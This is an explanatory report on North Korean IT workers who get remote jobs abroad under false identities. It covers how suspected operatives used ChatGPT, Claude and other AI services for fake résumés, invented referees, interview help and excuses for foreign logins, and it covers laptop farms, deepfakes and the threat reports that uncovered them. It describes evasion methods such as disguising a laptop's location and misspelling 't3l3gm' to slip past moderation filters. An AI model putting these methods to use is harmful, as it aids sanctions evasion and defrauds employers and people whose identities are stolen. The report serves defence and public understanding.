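# How suspected North Korean IT workers used ChatGPT to get and keep remote jobs

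## How does the North Korean IT worker scheme operate?

In the IT worker scheme, North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), earns foreign currency by placing programmers in remote jobs abroad under false identities. Their employers, mostly private companies in North America, Europe and East Asia, believe they have hired, for example, an American or a Ukrainian. Much of the pay goes to the North Korean state. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported banning accounts whose behaviour matched the scheme.

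False identities help North Korean programmers get around sanctions by letting them work online without a permit. Two United Nations Security Council resolutions from 2017 almost entirely closed the legal market for North Korean labour. Resolution 2375 bars member states from giving North Koreans work permits without special approval, and Resolution 2397 required member states to send home, by December 2019, those already earning money on their territory.

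The fullest official account is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, run the team, which took over the work of a disbanded UN expert panel. The team traces the workers to state bodies such as the Munitions Industry Department and the Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry, which spend at least part of the earnings on weapons. Some of the money also goes to domestic construction and consumer goods.

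The workers live and work in teams, and each team's manager must bring in at least $10,000 a month per worker. A worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of what he earns. The U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI warned in *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022) that some workers are likely victims of forced labour.

### From false identity to paycheck

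A worker first needs a persona, an invented or stolen identity with a name, a work history and online profiles. He can build one from a temporary phone number, an AI-generated face and forged papers. At Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company, a 15-person North Korean operation in Dandong, China, workers pasted their own portraits onto pictures of Chinese identity cards they found on the internet. They often looked up the card's real owner on LinkedIn and copied that person's work history.

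Other workers rent or buy an identity from a facilitator, a person outside North Korea who helps the scheme. Ukrainian brokers charge $120 to $160 on average for a package of verified accounts on freelance marketplaces, LinkedIn and payment services. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team suspects Ukrainian identities are popular because Western companies may want to help Ukrainians after Russia's invasion.

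The workers then apply for jobs, either directly to companies with remote openings or through marketplaces such as Upwork and Freelancer. In late 2024, one worker ran at least twelve personas across Europe and the United States and used some of them as references for others. On the marketplaces, workers try to move clients to the messaging app Telegram, spelling its name "t3l3gm" to get past the moderators' filters.

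An interview is harder to fake because the applicant's face and voice must match the identity documents. In 2022, the American agencies noted that workers preferred text chat to video calls. A facilitator can also do the interview for them. In July 2025 guidance, the FBI warned employers that the person who passes the interview is sometimes not the one who later does the job.

A company that hires a remote employee usually mails out a laptop and expects it to connect from the employee's stated country. The IT worker gives the company a facilitator's address. The facilitator connects the laptop to the home internet and installs remote-desktop software, which the worker uses to control it from China, Russia or North Korea. The employer sees a login from an ordinary house in the right country. A home or office that keeps many such laptops running is called a laptop farm, and some Ukrainian brokers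 rent offices with more than 50 devices.

The scheme relies heavily on these helpers. In 2024, authorities in Poland arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukraine-based facilitator who had supported at least 300 workers. North Koreans soon lost jobs at at least two American companies because they could no longer access the laptops.

Much of the work is real. Developers from one North Korean group in Laos freelanced for the same American software company for eight years, until November 2024. Another member of that group became a senior leader at an American start-up in 2022, commissioned up to $250,000 of work for it, and could pass some of that work to other North Koreans. Greig (2026) reported in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that, according to the FBI, the workers have more recently begun hiring freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to do their entire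 jobs for a fraction of the salary.

The salary goes to a facilitator's bank account, or to an account at a payment service such as Payoneer, PayPal or Wise. The facilitator keeps a share, about 10 percent in one Japanese case, and sends the rest on. Western payment companies have closed many of the workers' accounts, so more workers are probably turning to cryptocurrency. Their conversions likely stay below about $5,000 to $6,000 a day.

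North Korean officials abroad handle the last step in moving the money. Yu Pu Ung, who works in the Chinese city of Shenyang for the UN-sanctioned Tanchon Commercial Bank, processed nearly $4 million in payments through Chinese bank cards in late 2023. His clients included an IT worker from the Munitions Industry Department's 313 General Bureau.

### A laptop farm in Arizona

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, hosted laptops for the scheme from October 2020 to October 2023. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and money laundering conspiracy, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) gives the Justice Department's account of the case.

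Chapman helped North Korean workers use the identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 American companies, including an aerospace manufacturer and a top-five television network. The scheme brought in more than $17 million for her and for North Korea. She kept the companies' laptops at home, with notes recording which company and identity each belonged to. Investigators seized more than 90 of them in October 2023. She had also shipped 49 devices abroad, several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

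Chapman received wages in her own bank accounts by direct deposit and forged payroll checks in the stolen names. The court ordered her to forfeit about $285,000 due to the North Koreans and to pay another $176,850. Much of the income was reported to the tax authorities under the names of the real Americans, who then appeared to owe tax on it. Prosecutors said one of them could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number, according to Fortune (2025).

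Prosecutors have kept bringing such cases. Greig reported that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies.

### What it costs employers

An employer that pays a North Korean worker may be breaking sanctions law without knowing it. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, notes that civil penalties apply on a strict liability basis, so an employer can be penalised even if it did not know it was violating sanctions.

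The worker also has a login to the company's systems, which officials have grown more worried about. In 2022 the American agencies thought IT workers were unlikely to hack anyone themselves, although some had lent their access to North Korean hackers. In an August 2025 joint statement, Japan, the United States and South Korea called them "highly likely" to take part in malicious cyber activity, particularly against blockchain companies.

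Workers tend to begin extorting an employer once it discovers who they are. They copy the company's code to their personal accounts and threaten to release it unless the company pays, according to a January 2025 FBI warning quoted in WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). Mandiant, Google's threat-research business, told the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that these attempts had increased since late October 2024 and that the targets had become larger. Before that, a dismissed worker was more likely to recommend one of his other personas for the vacancy. By October 2026 the FBI was also describing threats of physical violence, some delivered in person by hired facilitators.

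### How much money it makes

The estimates below come from governments and UN experts. Most rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

| Estimate | Year | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| $350–800 million earned by IT workers worldwide | 2024 | Information from a state in the monitoring team; no method given |
| 1,000–2,000 workers outside North Korea | Early 2025 | Information from a state in the monitoring team |
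| 450–1,200 workers inside North Korea | Early 2025 | Same kind of source; the team calls its country counts conservative |
| 3,000–10,000 workers overseas | 2023 | UN Panel of Experts |
| 3,000 workers overseas, 1,000 at home | 2021 | One state in the monitoring team |
| Over $300,000 a year for some individuals | 2022 | US agencies; no method given |

Press accounts often put the revenue at "up to $800 million", and the U.S. Treasury Department puts it at "nearly $800 million in 2024". Both figures come from the top of a range that starts at less than half that amount. The monitoring team considered 2024 a slightly worse year for the scheme than 2023.

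The top of the range is also hard to reconcile with the team's other numbers, which fit the lower half better. The team's country-by-country counts for early 2025 add up to between about 1,600 and 3,100 workers, including those in North Korea. At the average of $10,000 a month that the team cites, they would earn between $195 million and $370 million a year in total. To reach $800 million, even 3,100 workers would each have to average more than $21,000 a month. Some workers do earn that much, and the headcount may well be too low, since the team has no number for Cambodia.

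### The official warnings, before and after ChatGPT

Nearly all of this was in place before chatbots were widely available. The American agencies issued their guidance on May 16, 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They described workers who borrowed or bought other people's accounts, doctored identity documents in Photoshop, padded their résumés with invented jobs and built simple portfolio websites to support them. The workers also used remote desktops to hide where they were. The agencies told employers to be suspicious of new hires who wanted a laptop sent to an address that wasn't on their identity documents. Chapman had also been hosting laptops for two years when ChatGPT was released.

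The United States and South Korea updated the guidance in October 2023. WaterISAC's *Additional Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2023) passed the FBI's version on to American water utilities, which suggests that officials thought the risk had spread widely.

In July 2025 guidance, the FBI said American facilitators were helping workers buy access to AI models and background-check programs. It advised employers to ask candidates on video to wave a hand in front of their face, which can make an AI-generated image glitch, and to require drug tests or fingerprinting in person where possible. By October 2026, workers were paying Americans to take the urine tests and submit the fingerprints for them, according to the FBI announcement that Greig quotes.

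The broadest warning so far is the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published on July 31 and signed by agencies of the eleven countries that run the monitoring team: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The foreign ministries of most of these countries signed, as did the FBI and the Japanese, South Korean and Canadian police. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on North Korean IT Workers* lists every signatory.

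The methods described in the alert are largely the same as in 2022: forged or borrowed identity documents, other people's bank accounts, payment in cryptocurrency, and software that hides the worker's location. The alert also describes laptop farms. The signatories report growing use of stand-ins, who open accounts, attend interviews and sometimes meet the client in person to win trust. They also report that workers commit currency trading fraud as a sideline, using automated systems they wrote themselves.

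The alert says that workers use "increasingly sophisticated methods, including the integration of AI" to hide their identities and expand abroad, but it gives no cases or figures. The signatories list clumsy machine translation in a profile and video that looks artificially generated as warning signs, though they note that large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) can now produce convincing text in a second language. They also credit many of the workers with "high-level skills in IT-related work", much as American agencies had called them "highly skilled" in 2022, which suggests that many could do the job without a chatbot.

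An unnamed North Korean Foreign Ministry spokesperson rejected the alert as "a stereotyped political accusation", according to The Star's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026).

Governments learn about the scheme mainly from arrests, bank records and complaints from employers. AI companies can see it in the use of their own services, and they publish some of what they find in threat-intelligence reports, which describe malicious activity on those services and how the company responded. A chatbot like ChatGPT runs on its maker's computers, so the company receives each request along with details of the account and connection it came from. It may see one account write a dozen résumés under different names and then ask for help with interview questions, while an employer sees only one plausible résumé from one applicant. Governments also use these reports. The Multilateral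 Sanctions Monitoring Team, for example, cites OpenAI's February 2025 report as evidence that North Korean hackers used the company's tools to debug code.

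## What did OpenAI find the accounts doing with ChatGPT?

OpenAI has published two cases that match the IT worker scheme, one in February 2025 and one in June 2025. Each takes up about three pages of a longer report that also covers propaganda, scams and hacking. Together, the cases describe requests for help with nearly every step, from the first résumé to the daily work. The only ChatGPT output OpenAI prints is one recruiting post, and it doesn't say how many requests of each kind the users made.

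### The February 2025 case

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described the first case, in which the company banned "dozens" of accounts while investigating deceptive job schemes. The users connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's location. They also used remote-desktop software and internet phone numbers, and much of this infrastructure appeared to be in the United States.

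Much of what the accounts requested was résumés, cover letters and online job profiles for applicants who did not exist. They often tailored a résumé to a particular job listing so that the applicant seemed to have the background the employer wanted. OpenAI's June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), later added that many of these personas supposedly lived in the United States and had worked at prominent companies.

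The users also invented people, which OpenAI calls "support" personas, to answer reference checks and recommend the applicants for openings. An employer who contacted one of these referees would be dealing with the same people who invented the applicant. The worker who ran at least twelve personas in late 2024 also used invented referees.

The users had ChatGPT write social media posts to recruit people who would host company laptops or lend their identities for background checks. They needed real people because ChatGPT could not supply a home in the right country or an identity with a real history. OpenAI reproduces one post that appeared on a social networking site, apparently to recruit Americans who would not know what they were helping with.

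The users seem to have asked ChatGPT for plausible answers to interview questions, both technical ones and behavioural ones about how a candidate has handled situations at work. OpenAI did not see them use its speech-to-speech tools, which reply aloud to a speaker. In the interviews it knew of, a person apparently spoke the answers ChatGPT had written. OpenAI could not have seen whether that person was also using another company's software to change their voice or face.

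Once they appeared to have been hired, the users asked ChatGPT to write code, solve technical problems and draft messages to coworkers. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked irregular hours or logged in from countries where they weren't supposed to be.

The cover stories are probably the most telling evidence. Many honest programmers use ChatGPT to write code or soften a message to a colleague, but far fewer need an explanation for a login from the wrong country, and fewer still have also invented their own job references.

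### What was new in June 2025

The June report describes several suspected campaigns to get remote jobs around the world in IT, software engineering and other fields. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned this time.

The biggest change was in how the users produced résumés. In the earlier case they had prompted ChatGPT by hand, but now some of them tried to automate the work by combining a job description, a template of skills and a persona's profile. Their scripts ran in a loop and generated work histories, degrees and references that were consistent with one another. The users also asked about building tools to manage and track their applications, which suggests they had, or expected to have, more than they could easily follow. OpenAI describes "some degree of" automation and résumés produced "at scale", but gives no figure for either.

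OpenAI divided the users into two likely groups. The core operators ran the scheme, automating the résumés, researching the technical setup and looking for helpers. The contractors apparently worked for them, filling in job applications and in some cases operating hardware, including inside the United States.

Text generated by both groups supports this split and suggests that the core operators hired the contractors. The core operators generated text resembling job advertisements for contractors in different parts of the world. The contractors generated what looked like messages to the core operators, asking about their pay and the personas they were using to apply for jobs. The core operators also wrote material to recruit laptop hosts in the United States, whose machines they or their contractors would use.

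Some of the people posing as applicants may have been in Africa. OpenAI mentions "some indicators" of this but does not describe them or name a country. A location in Africa would fit the FBI's later account of North Korean workers hiring freelancers in Nigeria and elsewhere, although those freelancers did the jobs, while the contractors OpenAI described mostly seem to have helped the workers get hired.

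The help with hiring tests had also become more specific. Users uploaded a persona's résumé and asked for answers based on it, so that replies about past experience would match what the employer had already read. They did this for application forms, real-time interview questions and coding assignments, which are small programming tasks that employers use to test candidates' skill. Most of the deception in these cases concerns who the applicant is, but using ChatGPT for a coding assignment also makes it a much weaker test.

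Users also asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the employer's country and how to avoid its security software. They researched private networking tools and ways to replace or alter the picture in a live video call. According to OpenAI, such tools could give someone lasting, hidden access to a company's systems and help them get past some identity checks that rely on live video. OpenAI does not report that the users fooled an employer with these methods.

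The account holders also used ChatGPT to help write small programs that move the mouse automatically or keep a computer awake. OpenAI thinks these were "possibly" for running laptops remotely. That makes sense, since a worker in another country can't use a laptop that has fallen asleep in a facilitator's home. But people with ordinary office jobs also use mouse movers to look busy.

| Stage | February 2025 | June 2025 |
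|---|---|---|
| Résumés and profiles | Prompted by hand, often for a specific listing | Partly automated, using job descriptions, skill templates and persona profiles |
| References | "Support" personas who vouched for applicants | References generated along with the work histories |
| Finding helpers | Posts seeking people to host laptops or lend identities | Text to recruit US laptop hosts, and apparent job advertisements for contractors |
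| Tests and interviews | Answers to technical and behavioural questions | Answers based on an uploaded résumé, including coding assignments |
| Hiding the arrangement | Cover stories for missed video calls, foreign logins and odd hours | Research into disguising a laptop's location and altering live video; programs to keep a computer awake |
| Doing the job | Code, troubleshooting and messages to coworkers | None described |
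| Accounts banned | "Dozens" | No number given |

The gap in the June column may exist because the banned accounts belonged mainly to people who handled applications, or because OpenAI did not repeat what it had already reported. It does not mean that the users had stopped using ChatGPT to do their jobs.

### An illustration: one invented application

The example below is invented. It combines uses from both cases, because OpenAI does not follow any real application from beginning to end.

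A logistics company in Ohio advertises for a remote programmer. A core operator's script combines the listing with the profile of "Mark Ellison", who supposedly lives near Denver and spent four years at a well-known retailer. ChatGPT writes a résumé that emphasises the warehouse software mentioned in the listing, and a matching cover letter.

A contractor in a third country takes over. He uploads the résumé to ChatGPT, asks it to answer the application questions and submits the answers. When the company sends a coding assignment, he uses ChatGPT for help with that too. He then has it draft a message asking the core operator when he will be paid.

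At the interview, the interviewer asks someone playing Ellison about a disagreement with a colleague, and ChatGPT suggests a story set at the retailer. The company then writes to Ellison's former manager, a "support" persona, and gets a warm reply that ChatGPT wrote.

The company hires Ellison and mails a laptop to a house near Denver. The woman who lives there had answered a post, written by ChatGPT, that offered easy money for looking after computers. A programmer in China connects to the laptop every night. He uses ChatGPT to write some of his code and most of his messages to the team. After three weeks his manager asks why his camera is always off and why he works at four in the morning. ChatGPT helps him invent the excuses that his webcam is broken and that he has a newborn baby.

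If all these people used ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had linked, its investigators could read their requests. They would have to infer from those requests whether the company had decided to hire Ellison, the laptop had arrived and the first salary payment had gone out. The users might be lying or mistaken about any of this.

### How far the attribution goes

OpenAI is cautious about saying who was behind the accounts. In both cases it writes that it "cannot determine the locations or nationalities" of the people involved. In February it found their behaviour "consistent with" methods that Microsoft and Google had attributed to an IT worker scheme, which OpenAI called only "potentially connected to North Korea". In June it called the core operators "potential DPRK-linked threat actors".

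OpenAI was more confident that the users were deceiving somebody. In June it "determined" that they had tried to use its models for a deceptive operation, though elsewhere in the same case it wrote that the job applications "may be" fraudulent. It is unclear whether the two cases involve the same people, because the June report first compares the new users to those in February and then refers to the earlier ones as "these actors", as if they were the same group.

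Location data is not much help in identifying North Korean workers. OpenAI notes in its October 2025 report that it blocks access to its services from North Korea. It also does not allow access from China, where many of the workers live. A worker in either country would probably need a VPN to reach ChatGPT, and OpenAI would then see the VPN server's address rather than the worker's.

The remaining evidence is the match in behaviour, which is stronger the more unusual the behaviour is. Tailoring a résumé with ChatGPT proves nothing. But it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a set of users who invent applicants and their referees, look for Americans to host laptops and need excuses for foreign logins. This is good evidence that people abroad were trying to get and keep jobs under false identities.

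It is weaker evidence that those people were North Korean. A fraud ring from another country would need the same fake résumés, American addresses and excuses for the same jobs. It could also have learned the methods from public warnings, which had described most of them since 2022. Even if North Koreans ran the scheme, the person behind a given account may have been a contractor in Africa who didn't know who was paying him.

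A match also depends on what investigators already know to look for. Any North Korean workers who use ChatGPT only to write code, in a way no published report has described, would look like other programmers. The two cases may therefore overrepresent workers whose habits were already known.

Another case in the February report shows how a partial match could mislead. OpenAI found accounts writing short English comments against a Chinese dissident, much like those of Spamouflage, a known Chinese propaganda operation. OpenAI wrote that, from the comments alone, it might have concluded that the accounts were probably part of Spamouflage. But the same users were placing long Spanish-language articles in Latin American news outlets, and some of the bylines pointed to a particular Chinese company. OpenAI treated the activity as a separate case. The IT worker cases match on many more points than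 that one did at first, but OpenAI doesn't name a company or person behind them.

OpenAI sometimes has firmer evidence that links an account to a specific event outside ChatGPT. In a Chinese-language hacking case from October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which has almost the same title as the June report, describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI published nothing comparable about the IT workers. It did not give the language of their prompts or the hours they kept, though it gave such details for several Chinese cases in the same reports. It may have withheld some of this evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it unless it is published.

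OpenAI's reports also give limited evidence of whether the deception worked. In February OpenAI said it could see "only a small portion" of the activity, and in June it said it could not independently assess the campaigns' success. Both times it said that measuring the impact would require information from others. The only results it traced outside ChatGPT were content on LinkedIn and the recruiting post, which may also have been on LinkedIn. OpenAI did not name an employer or give a salary in either case, and the statement that users went on to do paid work is based on their "appearing to gain employment". Some very likely did get jobs, since users sought excuses for missing video calls, which people rarely need with a company that hasn't hired them. But the reports don't establish that a résumé written by ChatGPT got anyone hired.

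### OpenAI's later reports

The October 2025 report contains no IT worker case. Its closest match is a brief mention of "scripted job applications" among the routine tasks of a Russian-language malware developer, whom OpenAI does not connect to North Korea.

The report also contains a case about "Korean-language operators", which is easy to confuse with the earlier two. Those users worked on malware and on the systems that attackers use to control infected computers. They also drafted phishing emails in Korean, many of them about cryptocurrency and imitating messages from government bodies or financial companies, and asked about ways to extract saved passwords and cookies from web browsers.

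OpenAI noticed an overlap with a report by Trellix, a security company, about tailored phishing emails to South Korean diplomatic missions. The users wrote in Korean and were active at hours that fit the time zones of China and the Korean peninsula. OpenAI considered this consistent with what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but said it was "not able to independently make an attribution". The language and hours were not enough to identify the users as North Korean, since South Koreans also speak Korean and share a time zone with the North. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaigns Trellix described.

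Many of the accounts were used for only one kind of task, and some of those tasks were ordinary, such as converting a Chrome extension so it could be sold in Apple's App Store. A freelance programmer might well take on such a job, but OpenAI does not suggest that these users were IT workers, and the ordinary requests are not enough evidence to conclude that they were.

Some press coverage left out the caveats. For example, Underhill (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Blocks Global Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* that OpenAI had disrupted hacking efforts "originating from Russia, North Korea, and China".

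OpenAI's 2026 reports have covered topics other than the IT worker scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, describes scams, influence operations, and a case in which users who were probably in China posed as an employer rather than as job applicants. Under the guise of a consulting firm, they drafted emails offering paid work to American officials and policy analysts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns.

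As of early December 2026, the June 2025 case seems to be the last one OpenAI has published on IT workers. In August 2026 it reported on a Cambodian scam network, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and on a Russian influence campaign. Its most recent threat report appears to be *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, which is about Russian and Iranian propaganda. The lack of newer cases doesn't show that IT workers have stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the cases in its October 2025 report as "examples" of what it has disrupted, so it may have banned more such accounts without writing about them.

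## What have other investigators found about AI in the scheme?

OpenAI could read what its users typed into ChatGPT, but it could not see what they did in interviews or on employers' laptops. Other investigators have seen some of that activity, and one other AI company has published its own case. Most of the remaining investigators sell security products or background checks, so they benefit when employers worry about the scheme.

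### Anthropic's case

Anthropic makes Claude, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes "a large number of accounts" that North Korean workers used to get and keep jobs at technology companies. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then more by exchanging threat data privately with others. It banned the accounts but did not say how many there were.

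The workers used Claude at much the same stages as the users in OpenAI's cases. They had it invent careers and project histories, tailor résumés, and help during live coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, answer colleagues' comments on that code, and draft messages. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also published a breakdown of the activity.

| Activity on Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| Front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
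| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Back-end development (the servers and data behind a website or app) | 3% |

Anthropic estimates that about 80 percent of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with someone who already had a job. If so, these workers mainly wanted help with the work itself, which OpenAI's account covers only briefly. The figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say whether it counted messages, conversations or accounts, or over what period. The shares also add up to 100 percent without a category for résumés or emails, although Anthropic says the workers used Claude for both.

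Anthropic's most striking claim is that the workers "appear unable to perform basic technical tasks or professional communication without AI assistance". Anthropic first calls this an "apparent dependency on AI", then a page later calls the dependency "complete". North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at places like Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic thinks AI has "effectively removed this constraint".

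The shorter summary on Anthropic's website goes further than the full report in two places. It says AI has "eliminated" the training constraint. It also presents the workers' jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue, as Anthropic's own finding, while the full report attributes that detail to "public reporting". Neither version names the employers or says how many there were.

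Anthropic labels the prompts it prints as evidence "simulated", meaning that its staff wrote them as illustrations. In them, users ask how to use Outlook, what "^_^" means, and which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from. Another user asks for a career summary in simple English without "AI terms", presumably so that it won't look machine-written.

If the real prompts were like these, the users were unfamiliar with office life in English and with some common tools. The prompts are weaker evidence that they couldn't program, because experienced programmers ask chatbots basic questions too. One of the simulated prompts is also too advanced for a beginner. It is about running Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, on a cluster of servers. Anthropic couldn't see what the users could have done without Claude, and officials who track the scheme credit many of the workers with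 high-level skills. Both accounts could be right if less able workers rely on chatbots more and therefore appear more often in an AI company's records.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that it polices how people use Claude. The idea that Claude can help an unskilled person get by in an engineering job also makes the product look good.

Anthropic calls the users North Korean without the caveats OpenAI attached to its own cases, but it does not publish its evidence. Since it started from accounts that others had reported, its attribution probably depends partly on those earlier reports.

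Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it contains no employment-fraud case. The only case in its section on scams is a network of dating apps whose AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The IT worker scheme may be absent because Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases, and the scheme was no longer novel by then.

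### AI services beyond the chatbots

Okta sells software that companies use to manage employee logins. In April 2025 it published a study of the online services used by people whom American authorities and other trusted parties had identified as North Korean agents. The study, *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams*, focuses on the scheme's facilitators.

Okta could see which services these people signed in to, but nothing they did after the login page. Its list of services is therefore an observation, while most of the uses it describes are guesses based on what each service offers. It found them signing in to:

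- messaging hubs that bring many phone, email and chat accounts together on one screen, some of which translate and summarise conversations
- tools that test a résumé against the software employers use to filter applications, then revise it until it scores better
- AI agents that fill in application forms and track each application
- automated mock interviews by webcam, with advice on lighting and conversation
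- short courses in programming languages and AI tools
- general-purpose chatbots, which they used "constantly"

Okta was surprised to find facilitators using recruitment platforms meant for employers. It suspects they advertise jobs at front companies to collect the résumés of honest applicants and learn what gets past résumé screening. Okta did not report seeing such an advertisement.

Okta doesn't say how many people, accounts or logins its study covered. It concludes that AI lets "minimally skilled" workers hold engineering jobs long enough to send money home, much as Anthropic argued four months later. But a login to a programming course doesn't show how well someone can program. Okta also sells identity checks for new hires, which it says this research directly influenced.

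The list is the more useful finding because it suggests that the accounts OpenAI banned were one part of a larger set of tools, many of them made for ordinary job seekers and recruiters.

### Inside one cell

Nisos, a company that investigates job applicants and employees for its clients, got a much closer look because a suspected North Korean worker applied for a job there. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2025, a supposed AI architect from Florida sent Nisos a résumé that repeated the job posting almost word for word. The résumé also claimed experience with tools from before those tools existed.

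During the interviews, the applicant's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. The interviewers then asked how a recent hurricane, which they had made up, had affected the applicant's home. The applicant calmly reported light rain and wind.

Nisos pretended to go along with the applicant and shipped a rigged laptop to the address it was given. The laptop's camera showed a closet stacked with computers. About 40 devices were on the network, roughly 20 of them in active use. According to Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, the company worked with law enforcement and used the applicant as an unwitting source for several months. Nisos also recognised several American employers in the laptop farm and warned them.

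Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes the group behind the application as up to 22 operatives working under team leads, a manager and an administrator. Each operative ran one to four personas. The group talked on the chat service Discord and tracked its results on a shared dashboard. The team leads pushed for a high volume of applications and had the operatives use résumé generators to tailor thousands of them.

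Between December 2024 and September 2025, the cell sent at least 166,893 applications and received at least 76 job offers. Nisos also gives the number of applications as "more than 170,000", which doesn't quite match. CFOtech Asia reports that the cell took part in more than 21,645 interviews.

That is about 2,200 applications and 285 interviews for every offer. Over roughly nine months, the average operative would have sent about 28 applications and done three or four interviews a day, including weekends. The interview total is so high that it may include short screening calls.

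It would be hard to tailor that many résumés by hand, so this is some of the best evidence that automation matters to the scheme. It does not show how much AI improved the results, because Nisos has no figures for the same cell without these tools. Almost none of the interviews led to a job, and the cell compensated by making many attempts.

AI had not replaced skilled help. Some operatives did their own work once hired, but others paid an outsider, whom they called a "bidder", to do it. The FBI has also described this outsourcing.

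Nisos has high confidence that the cell was North Korean. The operatives used Astrill, a VPN service popular with North Korean workers, as well as remote-control hardware and cryptocurrency payments that match earlier cases. At least three of them also mentioned "Tarak" in private messages. Nisos thinks this is probably Taraksan, a sparsely populated mountain area in North Korea, but has only moderate confidence in that location.

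This evidence is more direct than a chatbot's logs because it includes the operatives' own messages and records of their results. But it covers only one cell, and Nisos sells the kind of background investigation it advises employers to carry out.

### Coached answers, altered faces and stand-ins

Investigators have found workers using both software and other people to get through interviews. Besides AI coaching and accent training, the Nisos cell used remote-access overlays, which let a colleague put technical answers on the candidate's screen. An applicant who seems to be reading may therefore be reading an answer from an AI tool or from a colleague. Nisos's inference about its own applicant is reasonable, but the eye movements alone don't prove it.

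The best-known concern is the deepfake, AI-altered video that gives the speaker another person's face. The security company CrowdStrike saw North Korean workers search for face-swapping apps and pay for deepfake subscriptions, according to Gerut (2025), in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*. CrowdStrike concluded from this that the workers "very likely" use deepfakes in live interviews, and considered it plausible that one worker could interview for the same job several times with different faces. Okta writes that suspected North Korean personas had been recorded using such video in interviews, but does not say how often.

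A cell can also send someone else in an operative's place. The cell Nisos described recruited Americans, whom it called "natives", and paid them in cryptocurrency. Some hosted laptops, and some attended interviews or took drug tests. The operatives obtained driver's licences through state websites and altered the photographs to match whoever was going to appear. In one arrangement, the native appeared to the company as the employee while the North Korean did the work, and the two probably split the pay equally.

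These stand-ins provide a face and voice without AI, and the joint alert of July 2026 reported that their use was growing. Half a salary is a lot to pay if a cheap face-swapping subscription could do the same job, but stand-ins also do things software cannot, such as taking a drug test or receiving a laptop in the post.

### What employers' computers show

Huntress monitors its clients' computers and online accounts for intruders. Its *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* (August 2026) describes five people its clients employed that year who were probably North Korean workers. They worked in IT, sales and marketing, and the medical profession. These cases show that the scheme extends beyond programming jobs, but five are too few to show how far it has spread.

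Three of the five worked for an Australian healthcare client and claimed to be Chinese. They connected through Astrill, and their activity peaked at midnight Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea. Huntress points out that this is also during working hours in China and Australia, so it gave more weight to the workers' identity documents. Two of them submitted passports issued one day apart. The passport photos in their files were taken eight minutes apart on the same model of iPhone.

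The same two people's electricity bills, supposedly from a Chinese utility, linked to the website of a power company in Arizona. They also contained the words "dlutter" and "hassic", apparently misreadings of "clutter" and "hassle". Huntress thinks the forger used a cheap template from the internet. Any chatbot could have corrected those words, so it seems nobody used one to check the text.

The fourth worker had recently joined a financial services company. Hours after the laptop reached a private home, somebody plugged in a PiKVM, a small device for controlling a computer over the internet without installing software on it. A few days later, somebody connected a video capture card, which can feed video from another source into a Zoom call as if it came from a webcam. The card could help someone show an altered face, but Huntress reports no sign that this worker did so. The employer had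 noticed that the worker was reluctant to appear on camera and refused to show the room.

Huntress found the fifth, a sales and marketing employee, by searching its other clients' computers for the same two devices. This person's browser had extensions for translating and pronouncing English.

Huntress describes no chatbot use in any of the five cases, but this is only weak evidence that the workers didn't use one. Someone who controls the employer's laptop from a second computer can use ChatGPT on the second one, where the employer's security software can't detect it.

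### Counts that do not measure AI

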